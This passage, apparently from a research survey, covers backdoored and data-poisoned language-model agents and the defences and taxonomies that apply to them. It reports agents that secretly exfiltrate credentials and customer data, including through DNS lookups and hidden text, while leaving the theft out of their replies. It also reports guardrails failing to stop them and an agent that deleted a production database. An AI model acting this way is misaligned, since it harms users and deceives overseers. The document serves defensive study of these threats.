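Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Their first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoor changes the answer. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the part that verifies signatures.

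Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose training starts from a large set of random numbers. The attacker replaces those numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then trains the network honestly on clean data. Distinguishing the replacements from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

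These proofs cover classifiers, and the second covers only small, specialised ones. Khilar summarises later work that extends similar results to larger image models and some deep networks. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A company that downloads a model from a stranger therefore can't assume that a thorough enough test would reveal a backdoor.

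All of these attackers directly choose the weights, the random numbers or the model's function, which someone who can only poison data can't do. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because it leaves statistical traces that existing methods can find. They don't prove this, and the methods they cite look for those traces in the training data, which the buyer of a model seldom has.

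Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something more definite. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers, and the model learns this rule from a set $S$ of poisoned and clean examples. A defender with a similar set of examples could train a model in the same way and use it to recognise triggers:

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x),$$

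where $B$ checks whether the payload appears in response to input $x$. If the training taught the attacker's model the rule, it will teach the defender's model too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant with them.

Kaneko's experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one number in the list, the attackers' models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than chance.

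The theorem doesn't guarantee that a defender can detect poisoning. It covers only backdoors in which the secret rule enters the data through the response paired with each input, which excludes Bouaziz and colleagues' specially calculated passages. The defender also needs examples already sorted into triggers and non-triggers, up to as many as the attacker used. The shop could collect these from its logs after its agent had leaked many customers' details, but it would have none before the first leak.

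## Can the harm be stopped when the agent acts?

A company that can't tell whether its model is compromised can still limit what the model's output does. Hu and colleagues point out that, whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a particular command, and software can check that command before it runs. This check is especially useful when the trigger is ordinary text, such as a file path or an order note. The agent has to read such text, so the company can't strip it out as it could an odd string.

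The defender also has much less to search at this point. There are billions of possible triggers, but the shop's agent has only a few tools, and a payload must use one of them to act on the shop's systems. Hardening the model doesn't change this last step. *NOMOS* (2026), a proposal for checking tool calls against written rules, observes that the tool still runs whatever call the model finally makes.

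The check has to be in the software, because an instruction to the model isn't enough. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained an 8B Qwen model to steal a secret from its machine at the start of any conversation in which it could run shell commands. When they added system prompts that forbade such commands, the model still ran the command in all 20 trials.

### Two guardrails that missed the leak

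Boisvert and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf guardrails on their poisoned agents. LlamaFirewall checked for prompt injections, hidden characters and insecure code, and Granite Guardian checked for jailbreaks and harmful or unethical content. If a guardrail flagged something the agent had read or was about to do, the task ended immediately. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

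| Poisoned agent | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, environment poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web, environment poisoning | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |
| Retail, half of the traces poisoned directly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web, a quarter of the examples poisoned directly | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The guardrails' false-alarm rate was at most 3.3% in the retail and airline tests, but they rarely raised alarms at all. The largest improvement was on airline tasks, where LlamaFirewall cut one 3B model's leak rate from 55% to 37%. On the same tasks, however, a 7B model leaked slightly more often with the guardrail than without it.

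Like the guardrails that screened the training data, these were weak because they judged each input and each action in isolation. In one retail trace, the trigger reads like routine legal text, so an input check finds nothing wrong. The outgoing call contains ordinary customer data, and only the rest of the conversation shows that nobody asked the agent to send it.

This doesn't explain all the failures. In the environment-poisoning tests, the agent's input contained an explicit injected instruction, which LlamaFirewall's injection filter is meant to catch, but the filter stopped none of the retail attacks.

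### A monitor that reads the conversation

A later experiment had much better results. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models so that, once the system date reached a chosen year, they added a credential-stealing command to the one the user requested. The researchers then built a two-stage monitor. A small classifier rates each tool call as safe, warning or critical, using only the call itself. Critical calls go to a language-model judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

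They tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a 2B Qwen judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With a 0.8B Qwen judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The classifier caught every malicious call without reading the conversation, so context was needed here only to reduce false alarms. The smallest judge reversed the classifier's correct decision on two real attacks, which made detection slightly worse than with no judge.

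Even a low false positive rate adds up over a long task. If the shop's agent makes a dozen calls to settle a complaint, and false alarms are independent, the chance that the monitor wrongly blocks at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0173)^{12} \approx 19\%.$$

With the classifier alone it would be about 88%. The delay would probably be shorter than in the test, though. The published rates imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. If attacks were rare, the average delay with the 2B judge would be closer to 200 ms.

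The 100% detection rate is less impressive than it looks because, as Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge, every malicious call contained the same command. A command that uploads credentials is also suspicious whatever the user asked for. The shop agent's leak looks much more like a normal request to a parcel carrier, and if the classifier rated it safe, the judge would never receive it. The shop could send more calls to the judge, but when the researchers included calls rated as warnings, false alarms rose from 1.73% to 4.45%.

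### Taking away what the agent doesn't need

Ordinary security measures don't have to recognise an attack. They make certain actions impossible for everyone, including an agent that is working normally.

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its current task requires. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends withdrawing or narrowing an agent's permissions when the task ends. At the shop, the harness could verify a customer's identity and then let the lookup tool return only that customer's orders. A triggered agent might still leak that customer's details, but it couldn't retrieve the whole customer list.

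The web-request tool is a bigger risk because the model chooses both the destination and the contents. The shop could replace it with a function that accepts only an order number, and have ordinary code send the right address to the right carrier. The model could still book an unnecessary delivery but couldn't choose who receives the data.

When Haryati and Zychlinski removed the shell tool, their model never attempted the theft. They had trained it not to attempt it in that situation, so the result partly reflects the attack's design, but the model couldn't have run the command without the tool anyway.

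Least privilege can't remove a permission that the job requires, so an agent that issues refunds can issue a wrongful one. A shop can limit the damage by allowing refunds only to the original payment method and only up to the price of the order, but an attacker who had bought something could still get it for free.

### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A sandbox is an environment where the agent's commands run with little access to the rest of the system. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a sandbox limits the effects of malicious output even when the model's reasoning is compromised. It would suit the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned, because the attacker's script might run, but only inside a disposable container with nothing valuable in it. It would do much less for the shop, whose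 agent is supposed to change records and contact services outside the sandbox.

The same review covers limits on how often an agent may use a tool. These limits would slow down a payload that leaks a thousand records one at a time, but they can't stop one that needs only a single action to do serious damage.

A list of permitted network destinations stops the leak to an unknown server if the list covers every route out. Haryati and Zychlinski tested a firewall that blocked everything except name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's numerical address. Their model hid the secret in the lookups and got it out in five of the six tool-call formats they tried. When they set the lookup service to answer only for approved names, the model made the same attempt and nothing left the network. This was a single configuration, but it suggests that the control works when every route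 is covered.

Theft through an approved channel is harder to prevent. Zhang and Pei trained agents that disguised stolen details as search requests, and the filters in their tests examined the search results but not the requests. They acknowledge that strict lists of approved services reduce the risk, but agents that people host themselves often have both stored personal details and unrestricted web access.

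At the shop, a payload could make the agent change a customer's contact address and then send an order confirmation to the new one. Both steps use approved tools, and the email goes through an approved service. Requiring the customer to confirm the change from the old address would stop this particular sequence.

A destination list also doesn't prevent deletion. To guard against it, Matsuoka suggests read-only access where possible, a separate program that rejects bulk deletions, and backups that the agent's credentials don't allow it to change. A triggered agent's deletion request would then fail, leaving useful evidence.

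### Asking a person first

The survey of threats and defences also recommends human approval for actions that have a large effect and are hard to reverse. For the shop, those might be large refunds, deletions and changes to contact details. The approver would reject an obviously unjustified refund of £900, but would probably allow a request to send order data to a server with a plausible name, because it would look like routine work.

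When a person has to approve an agent's actions, the harness should display the exact call, including its destination and contents. In the main tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, 95% to 97% of the time the backdoored agents issued the malicious call alongside the one the user wanted. They never mentioned the theft in their replies, so someone who approved an action based on the agent's own summary would see only the legitimate call.

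Approval also takes time. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day with a dozen calls each, and a person spends five seconds on every call, the checking takes nearly 17 hours a day, which people don't keep up. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who review each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the model keeps getting things right. If a backdoor stays inactive for months, users may have stopped reviewing calls by the time it activates, so the shop would do better to require human approval only for a few important actions.

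### Undoing the damage

If the harness logs each call along with the previous value of whatever it changed, the shop can restore a delivery address or a deleted order. It may be able to recover a refund. It can't take back customer details once someone else has them, so logs help much more with sabotage than with theft.

Logs also help only if someone acts on them. When Haryati and Zychlinski restricted name lookups, the log recorded the refused requests, which contained the secret, but the run continued to the end. They recommend planting canary secrets, fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm. The shop could also plant an invented customer record. This would reveal an agent that copied the whole database, but not one that leaked only the record of the customer it was serving.

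### Payloads with nothing to block

Some harm comes through the kind of output an agent is supposed to produce. A coding agent's job is to edit files, so it can add a subtle security flaw through a permitted call, in a permitted folder, with no network traffic. A control on tool calls would therefore allow the edit. The harm comes later, when somebody runs the program elsewhere. Code review and security testing might find the flaw, as they might find one written by a person.

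Ordinary text can also carry secrets. Matsuoka describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking prose and a receiver recovered them correctly 87% of the time. Each message held only about four characters, which could be enough for a short access code but would be a slow way to steal a customer database.

### What the controls cost

Running an agent offline is the most reliable way to prevent theft over a network. Haryati and Zychlinski found that a fully offline sandbox contained their attack, but they note that most agents would be nearly useless in one because they couldn't install software, read documentation or contact other services. The shop's agent, for example, couldn't book a delivery.

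Less drastic measures also go unused. Sandboxing is off by default in OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, and Matsuoka cites a survey of 82 public OpenClaw configurations that found sandboxing enabled in none of them.

### Controls designed for prompt injection

Researchers developed many of these controls to stop prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, describes defences such as checking that an action fits the user's task and limiting which tools an agent may use. Tests on agents with backdoors are much rarer. The experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues and by Haryati and Zychlinski cover monitoring, network restrictions and the removal of a tool, but not human approval or recovery from logs.

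Both experiments assume that the attacker trains and publishes the model. This assumption matters less for stopping a harmful call than for detecting a backdoor in the weights, because the harness receives the same call however the backdoor got there. For the same reason, a fixed rule that refuses a call should work equally well against an injection and a backdoor.

Defences that depend on where an instruction came from may not work against a compromised model. Some trust the user's request and treat tool outputs as suspect, but the ordinary trigger that Hu and colleagues tested appears in the user's request, and the instruction is in the model's weights. Progent checks every call against fixed rules, but a language model writes and updates those rules for each task. If the shop gave that job to its compromised model, the trigger might affect the rules as well. *NOMOS* avoids this risk by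 preparing its rules in advance from a written policy and calling no model while the agent works.

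## How do security taxonomies classify this threat?

Companies often use published lists of threats to decide what to check. Respan (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents, notes that auditors and large customers treat the best-known lists as a baseline, even though the lists have no legal force. A threat's place in these lists therefore affects who looks for it, and one prominent list of risks to agents has no entry for training-data compromise.

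Taxonomies differ mainly because they sort threats by different things. The leak from the shop's agent is a privacy breach if we sort by the attacker's goal, and data poisoning if we sort by technique. It belongs to development if we sort by life-cycle stage, because the attacker corrupted the traces before the shop deployed the agent. It belongs to the model if we sort by component, although the customer's details leave through a tool. All of these labels are correct, so a company that looks under only one of them may miss the attack.

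Even a single sorting rule can give unclear results. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free software security guidance, sorts threats by stage in one of its guides. Its *3. Development-time threats* places training data in the development stage, except when a model keeps learning from data collected in use. If the shop turned each month's customer conversations into new traces, an order note could be an ordinary input in May and training data in June.

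### OWASP's list for language-model applications

OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications lists the risks its contributors consider most serious. Every edition has included poisoning, under a different number each time.

| Edition | Entry | Where the poisoning can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLM03, Training Data Poisoning | Training data |
| 2025 | LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning | Pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data |
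| 2026 | LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning | Anywhere a developer collects, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, and in the distribution of models |

Embedding data is text that a program has converted into lists of numbers, usually to search it by meaning. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. According to Respan, the new entry also covers fine-tuning subversion, in which someone uses fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training or install a trigger.

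With this wide scope, one entry now covers problems that need different repairs, such as a false document in the shop's search index and a backdoor in its model's weights. The false document may also come under a separate entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which deals with attacks on search indexes.

Poisoning's fall in the ranking doesn't show that experts worry less about it. In the 2025 edition, sensitive information disclosure and supply-chain risks moved ahead of poisoning, but poisoning moved ahead of unsafe handling of a model's output. In 2026, only Excessive Agency overtook it, rising from sixth place to third. Excessive Agency is the danger of giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs.

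Earlier editions relied entirely on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 real incidents from public databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. As Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains, the vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Suppose $V$ is a risk's standing in the vote and $I$ its standing in the incident record, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighting then works roughly like this:

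$$\text{score} = 0.75\,V + 0.25\,I.$$

A risk with a vote of 0.8 and no recorded incidents would score 0.6, the same as a risk with 0.6 for both votes and incidents. Professional opinion alone can therefore put a risk fairly high on the list.

The vote and the incident record differed sharply for some risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection the most serious risk, but by incident count alone it wouldn't have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Respan, Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine make no such comparison for poisoning, and none of them reports how many incidents involved it. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from another security vendor, reports that no survey or analyst source checked for the guide gave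 a figure for how often poisoning happens. Poisoning's fifth place is best understood as a judgement about its seriousness, not an estimate of its frequency.

Incident databases would also be a poor way to count backdoors. OWASP's project leads attribute the low count for prompt injection to companies' efforts to stop it. Backdoors may be undercounted because the victim may never learn the cause. If the shop noticed its leak, it would probably report a disclosure of customer data or an agent with too many permissions, and the incident would be counted under one of those entries. Only an investigator who traced the leak to the weights, and then to the training data, would record it as poisoning.

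### What OWASP advises

Most of the attack scenarios in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* end with a model producing biased, toxic or false text. In one scenario, which is much closer to the threat to agents, an attacker plants a trigger that could lead to "authentication bypass, data exfiltration or hidden command execution".

OWASP recommends that developers record where their data came from, vet its suppliers, keep every version of a dataset, watch for anomalies during training and test their own models by attacking them. Comparing dataset versions, like checking hashes, would reveal later edits to the shop's stored traces but not poison already in them when the shop bought them.

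Another recommendation is to keep information from users in a searchable database instead of training on it, so that developers can correct it without retraining the model. This makes poisoned data easier to remove, but it also gives attackers a different target. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warns that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory rather than fine-tuning, which moves "fine-tuning-style risks" out of controlled training pipelines and into running systems. The shop might prefer a database because it can't clean poisoned data out of the model's weights, but it would then have to control who can write to the database for as long as the agent is in use.

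### A separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, the language-model list covers models used as components in an application, while the agentic list covers models that use tools and memory and take actions that affect other systems. OWASP presents the lists as complementary and advises companies with agents to read both.

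The agentic list has no separate entry for training data, but three of its entries are closely related. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, described its entries in slides from January 2026, partly using the wording of a release candidate.

Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers tools, prompts, models and other agents that an agent obtains from outside and trusts without enough checking. A downloaded model with a backdoor fits this description reasonably well. Poisoned traces fit less well, because Sotiropoulos's description concerns things an agent loads while it runs. The shop's agent never loads its training traces, which affect it only through its weights.

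Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), the entry whose name most suggests training-data compromise, covers false content in an agent's notes, its document store or its current input. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker gets text into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, which then gives wrong answers weeks later, although its weights are unchanged. The release candidate called this entry Memory and Context Injection. The final name appears in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance.

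Rogue Agents (ASI10) describes a result, in which an agent departs from its purpose because of repeated injections, gradual drift or a compromised component. The agent may evade monitoring or use its tools in unexpected ways. A triggered backdoor could look like this, but Sotiropoulos's example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database with no attacker involved. Someone following this entry would watch the agent's behaviour closely but have little reason to ask who supplied its traces.

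Other entries could describe what a poisoned agent does. If the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues trained ran the attacker's script, a security team might record it as Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05). The team might record the shop's leak as Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02). Both labels would point the team to useful controls on the agent's actions, but Sotiropoulos attributes these problems mostly to manipulated inputs and excessive privileges. A team that accepted this explanation would search the agent's inputs for an injected instruction that wasn't there.

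OWASP has tried to connect its lists with each other and with outside schemes. An appendix to the 2026 language-model edition maps all ten risks to fixed versions of nine frameworks, including the agentic list. Invicti notes explicit references to the agentic list in the entries for Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption (the risk of runaway computing costs), but doesn't mention any for poisoning. A larger tool, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. These mappings can save a compliance team a lot of searching once it knows which entry it needs, but they are less useful to a team that has seen an odd tool call and doesn't know its cause.

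### NIST's classes of poisoning

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, sort by several things at once. They consider the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage, the attacker's goal, the attacker's access and the attacker's knowledge. Each class of attack has an identifier and can appear under more than one goal. For generative AI, which includes language models, the index has four main classes of poisoning:

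| Class | Identifier | Listed under |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | Supply chain |

An availability attack stops people from getting reliable service, an integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and a privacy attack exposes restricted information. The shop's leak is backdoor poisoning with a privacy goal. If the payload issued refunds to the attacker instead, it would still be backdoor poisoning, but the goal would be integrity. A payload that deleted every open order would mostly harm availability, but the index lists only data poisoning in that category, not backdoor poisoning. These categories suit a model that gives bad answers better than one that can damage other systems.

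The index also puts "Training Data Attacks" (NISTAML.037) under privacy, although the matching passage in the text covers attacks on pretraining and fine-tuning in general. In June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on the page where the index begins in the report by Vassilev and colleagues, so anyone building a database around these identifiers should check for a corrected version.

Classifying attacks by the attacker's access is probably the most useful part of the scheme for agents, although some recent attacks don't fit it neatly. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks on predictive AI, such as image classifiers, require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time, because the attacker has to supply the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested an ordinary trigger that the victim supplies, so the attacker doesn't need to control the inputs.

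Environment poisoning combines two kinds of access that the taxonomy treats separately. Vassilev and colleagues use "resource control" for the ability to change web pages or documents that a model will read while in use, and associate it with prompt injection. "Training data control" is the ability to add or change training examples. An attacker who plants an instruction on a page that a teacher model visits starts with resource control. When the developer saves the teacher's actions as training traces, the attacker also gains some training data control, without direct access to the dataset.

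In a short passage on agents, Vassilev and colleagues explain that tools make attacks on generative AI more serious, because a hijacked agent can run code or send out data. The examples they name are direct and indirect prompt injection. They cover poisoning separately, under the supply chain, and the harms they describe there include bad summaries and insecure code suggestions. They note that research on agent security was still at an early stage. Most of the experiments on poisoned agents came later.

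Besides hashes and data filters, they recommend that developers treat a model as an untrusted component and design the application accordingly. This seems the most useful advice for a company that can't inspect its supplier's training data, because it leads to the same restrictions on tools, permissions and network access that limit a backdoor's payload.

The taxonomy excludes conventional break-ins, which other security frameworks cover. If a criminal stole a password and edited the shop's stored traces, the taxonomy would cover the resulting backdoor, but the theft would fall under guidance such as CISA's *AI Data Security*.

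### Two groupings in the same month

In January 2026 a centre within NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the risks of using machine-learning models into three groups. The first is adversarial attacks during training or use, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The second is "models with intentionally placed backdoors". The third is uncompromised models that still do harm, for example by meeting the letter of an objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

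A backdoor that an outsider planted through poisoned traces could fit in either of the first two groups. The notice doesn't limit the backdoor group to models whose own makers hid something in them, though the officials may have had those models in mind.

NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary released a few days later, groups the threats differently. It lists poisoned models as an example of "insecure models" and prompt injection as the example of a model encountering hostile data. The third group is unchanged.

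The summary's version is more practical for a company that deploys someone else's model, because the company has to deal with the same faulty weights whether a stranger or the publisher planted the backdoor. The full notice is more useful to the model's developer, who needs to know that attackers can interfere during training as well as in use. Neither version gives investigators a way to classify a leak before they know its cause. Dixit found that an agent leaked more often even after fine-tuning on harmless traces, so a rise in leaks could have no attacker behind it and belong in the last group.

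In the notice, NIST also asked which documents model developers could give companies that build agents on their models, and how those companies might undo an agent's unwanted actions. The comment period closed on 9 March 2026, and NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. A requirement to document training data would be particularly relevant to this threat, because an agent's builder often has no other way to learn what the model was trained on.

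### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

*ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), a catalogue from the American research non-profit MITRE, classifies attacks by what the attacker does. It had reached version 2026.07 by mid-2026. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that includes definitions of the ATLAS techniques.

MITRE's *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020) covers changes to a dataset or its labels that plant a hidden vulnerability, which inputs containing a trigger later activate. According to MITRE, an attacker can do this either by compromising part of the AI supply chain or by poisoning the data after gaining access to the victim's system. Planted web comments fit this definition only if we count the open web as a supplier. The definition also assumes a trigger, so it does not fit well with a bias that shows in every conversation, such as the preference for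 one company that Graf and colleagues planted.

MITRE's *Poison AI Model* (AML.T0018.000) covers direct changes to a model's weights, further fine-tuning and training on poisoned data. Training on poisoned data overlaps with *Poison Training Data*, and a sensible way to separate the two techniques is by who trains the model. If the attacker corrupts the data and an unsuspecting developer trains the model, *Poison Training Data* describes the attacker's action better. If the attacker trains the model and then publishes it, as in the experiments by Zhang and Pei, *Poison AI Model* fits better.

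MITRE's broader technique, *Manipulate AI Model* (AML.T0018), covers both learned backdoors and malware that runs when someone loads a model's file. Vectra AI reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top-trending repository on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. That case would fall under the technique if the malware was inside the model file. A scanner that looks for malicious code might catch such malware but would miss a learned backdoor.

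Identifiers from these catalogues need a date because their names and numbers change. A Japanese translation of OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry links it to MITRE's AML.T0018 under an older name, Backdoor ML Model. MITRE has since broadened that name but kept the number. OWASP changed the number of its poisoning entry, though not the name, so the label LLM04 on a bug report meant poisoning in 2025 but would mean a supply-chain problem in the 2026 edition.

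D3FEND doesn't yet link any of the three techniques to the parts of a computer system they affect, though readers can contribute those links. A defender can therefore use it to look up the attack, but not yet to find which defences apply.

### Three attacks in six schemes

The table shows the differences using particular attacks. The poisoned web text teaches an agent to run a command when a trigger appears, as in the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues. The trace-collection site contains an instruction that makes a teacher model record a leak, as in the experiment by Boisvert and colleagues. The downloaded model has a backdoor when its publisher releases it. The entries are the closest matches to the published definitions, but a reasonable analyst might choose differently in a few cells.

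| Scheme | Poisoned web text | Poisoned trace-collection site | Backdoored downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language-model list (2026) | LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning | LLM01, Prompt Injection, for the teacher; LLM05 for the trained agent | LLM04, Supply Chain, and LLM05 |
| Sotiropoulos's account of the agentic list | No direct match | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, for the teacher; no direct match for the trained agent | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
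| Taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | Backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023 | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, then NISTAML.023 | Model poisoning, NISTAML.051 |
| NIST, full notice | Adversarial attack | Adversarial attack | Intentionally placed backdoor |
| NIST, summary | Insecure model | Hostile data for the teacher; insecure model for the trained agent | Insecure model |
| MITRE | Poison Training Data, AML.T0020 | AML.T0020 | Poison AI Model, AML.T0018.000 |

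An attack at the trace-collection site is the hardest to classify, because it begins against a running agent and ends as a fault in a different model. If the developer's security team finds the hostile page and logs a prompt injection, it would usually block the page, clear the teacher's input and close the case. The malicious traces could then stay in the training set, and the agent trained on them would inherit the leak. To prevent this, the team would have to check whether anyone had saved the teacher's output for training, but the label "prompt injection" gives them no reason to do so.

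A downloaded model matches a category in every taxonomy. At the same company, the team that handles suppliers and the team that handles models could therefore each assume that the other was responsible.

### Does poisoning belong on the agents' list?

A company that relied only on the agentic list could carefully examine its agent's tools, credentials, memory and outside components without asking where the training traces came from. OWASP's advice to read both lists addresses this in principle, but it works only if the agent's builders realise that an entry about models applies to them.

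That entry may also lead them to test for the wrong thing. A list about models naturally describes harm as bad output, and the detectors researchers have built mostly look for fixed sentences, unsafe replies or insecure code. An agent's tools and permissions determine how much harm a backdoor can do, so a severity rating for the model alone is a poor measure of the danger to the shop.

Respan points out that an outside tester can check for some of OWASP's risks by talking to the finished agent, but that checking for poisoning requires seeing how the developer collected data and built the model. It recommends reporting any risk that the tests couldn't reach as untested. If the shop hired a firm to attack its agent through the chat window and the firm found no backdoor, the report should still list poisoning as untested.

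There are still good reasons to classify poisoning as a threat to models. The fault is in the weights, and the people best placed to prevent it are those who choose the training data, often long before anyone decides which tools the model will have. As Vassilev and colleagues observe, different organisations commonly collect the data, train the model and build the application, and a weakness in one model can affect many products. Someone could also connect a chatbot's model to tools later. If poisoning counted as a threat only to agents, a chatbot developer might see no need to guard against it.

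A list of ten also has limited room. When OWASP revised the language-model list for 2026, it added new attacks to existing entries because it judged that thin new categories would split up the list with little benefit. Sotiropoulos said one goal for the agentic list was to base it on real incidents and exploits. Matsuoka found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model, so a separate entry for poisoned agents would have to replace a risk with better evidence.

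The agent's builders can also limit the damage without knowing its cause. Respan says Excessive Agency covers damaging actions "regardless of what caused the model to misbehave". Fixed rules on tool calls can stop many of these actions. OWASP (2026) has since taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such rules while an agent runs.

These arguments are convincing for poisoned web text. The shop can't filter a pretraining corpus, so an entry on the agentic list would mostly describe a problem that only its supplier can fix. The arguments are weaker for traces. A company that builds an agent may well record or buy the traces itself, and the hostile page in the experiment by Boisvert and colleagues attacked an agent while it was browsing. The people who could prevent that attack are also the most likely readers of the agentic list. OWASP could reach them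 without an eleventh entry by extending the supply-chain entry to cover the datasets and recorded traces used to train an agent. Sotiropoulos's slides already include datasets beside models in the supply chain.
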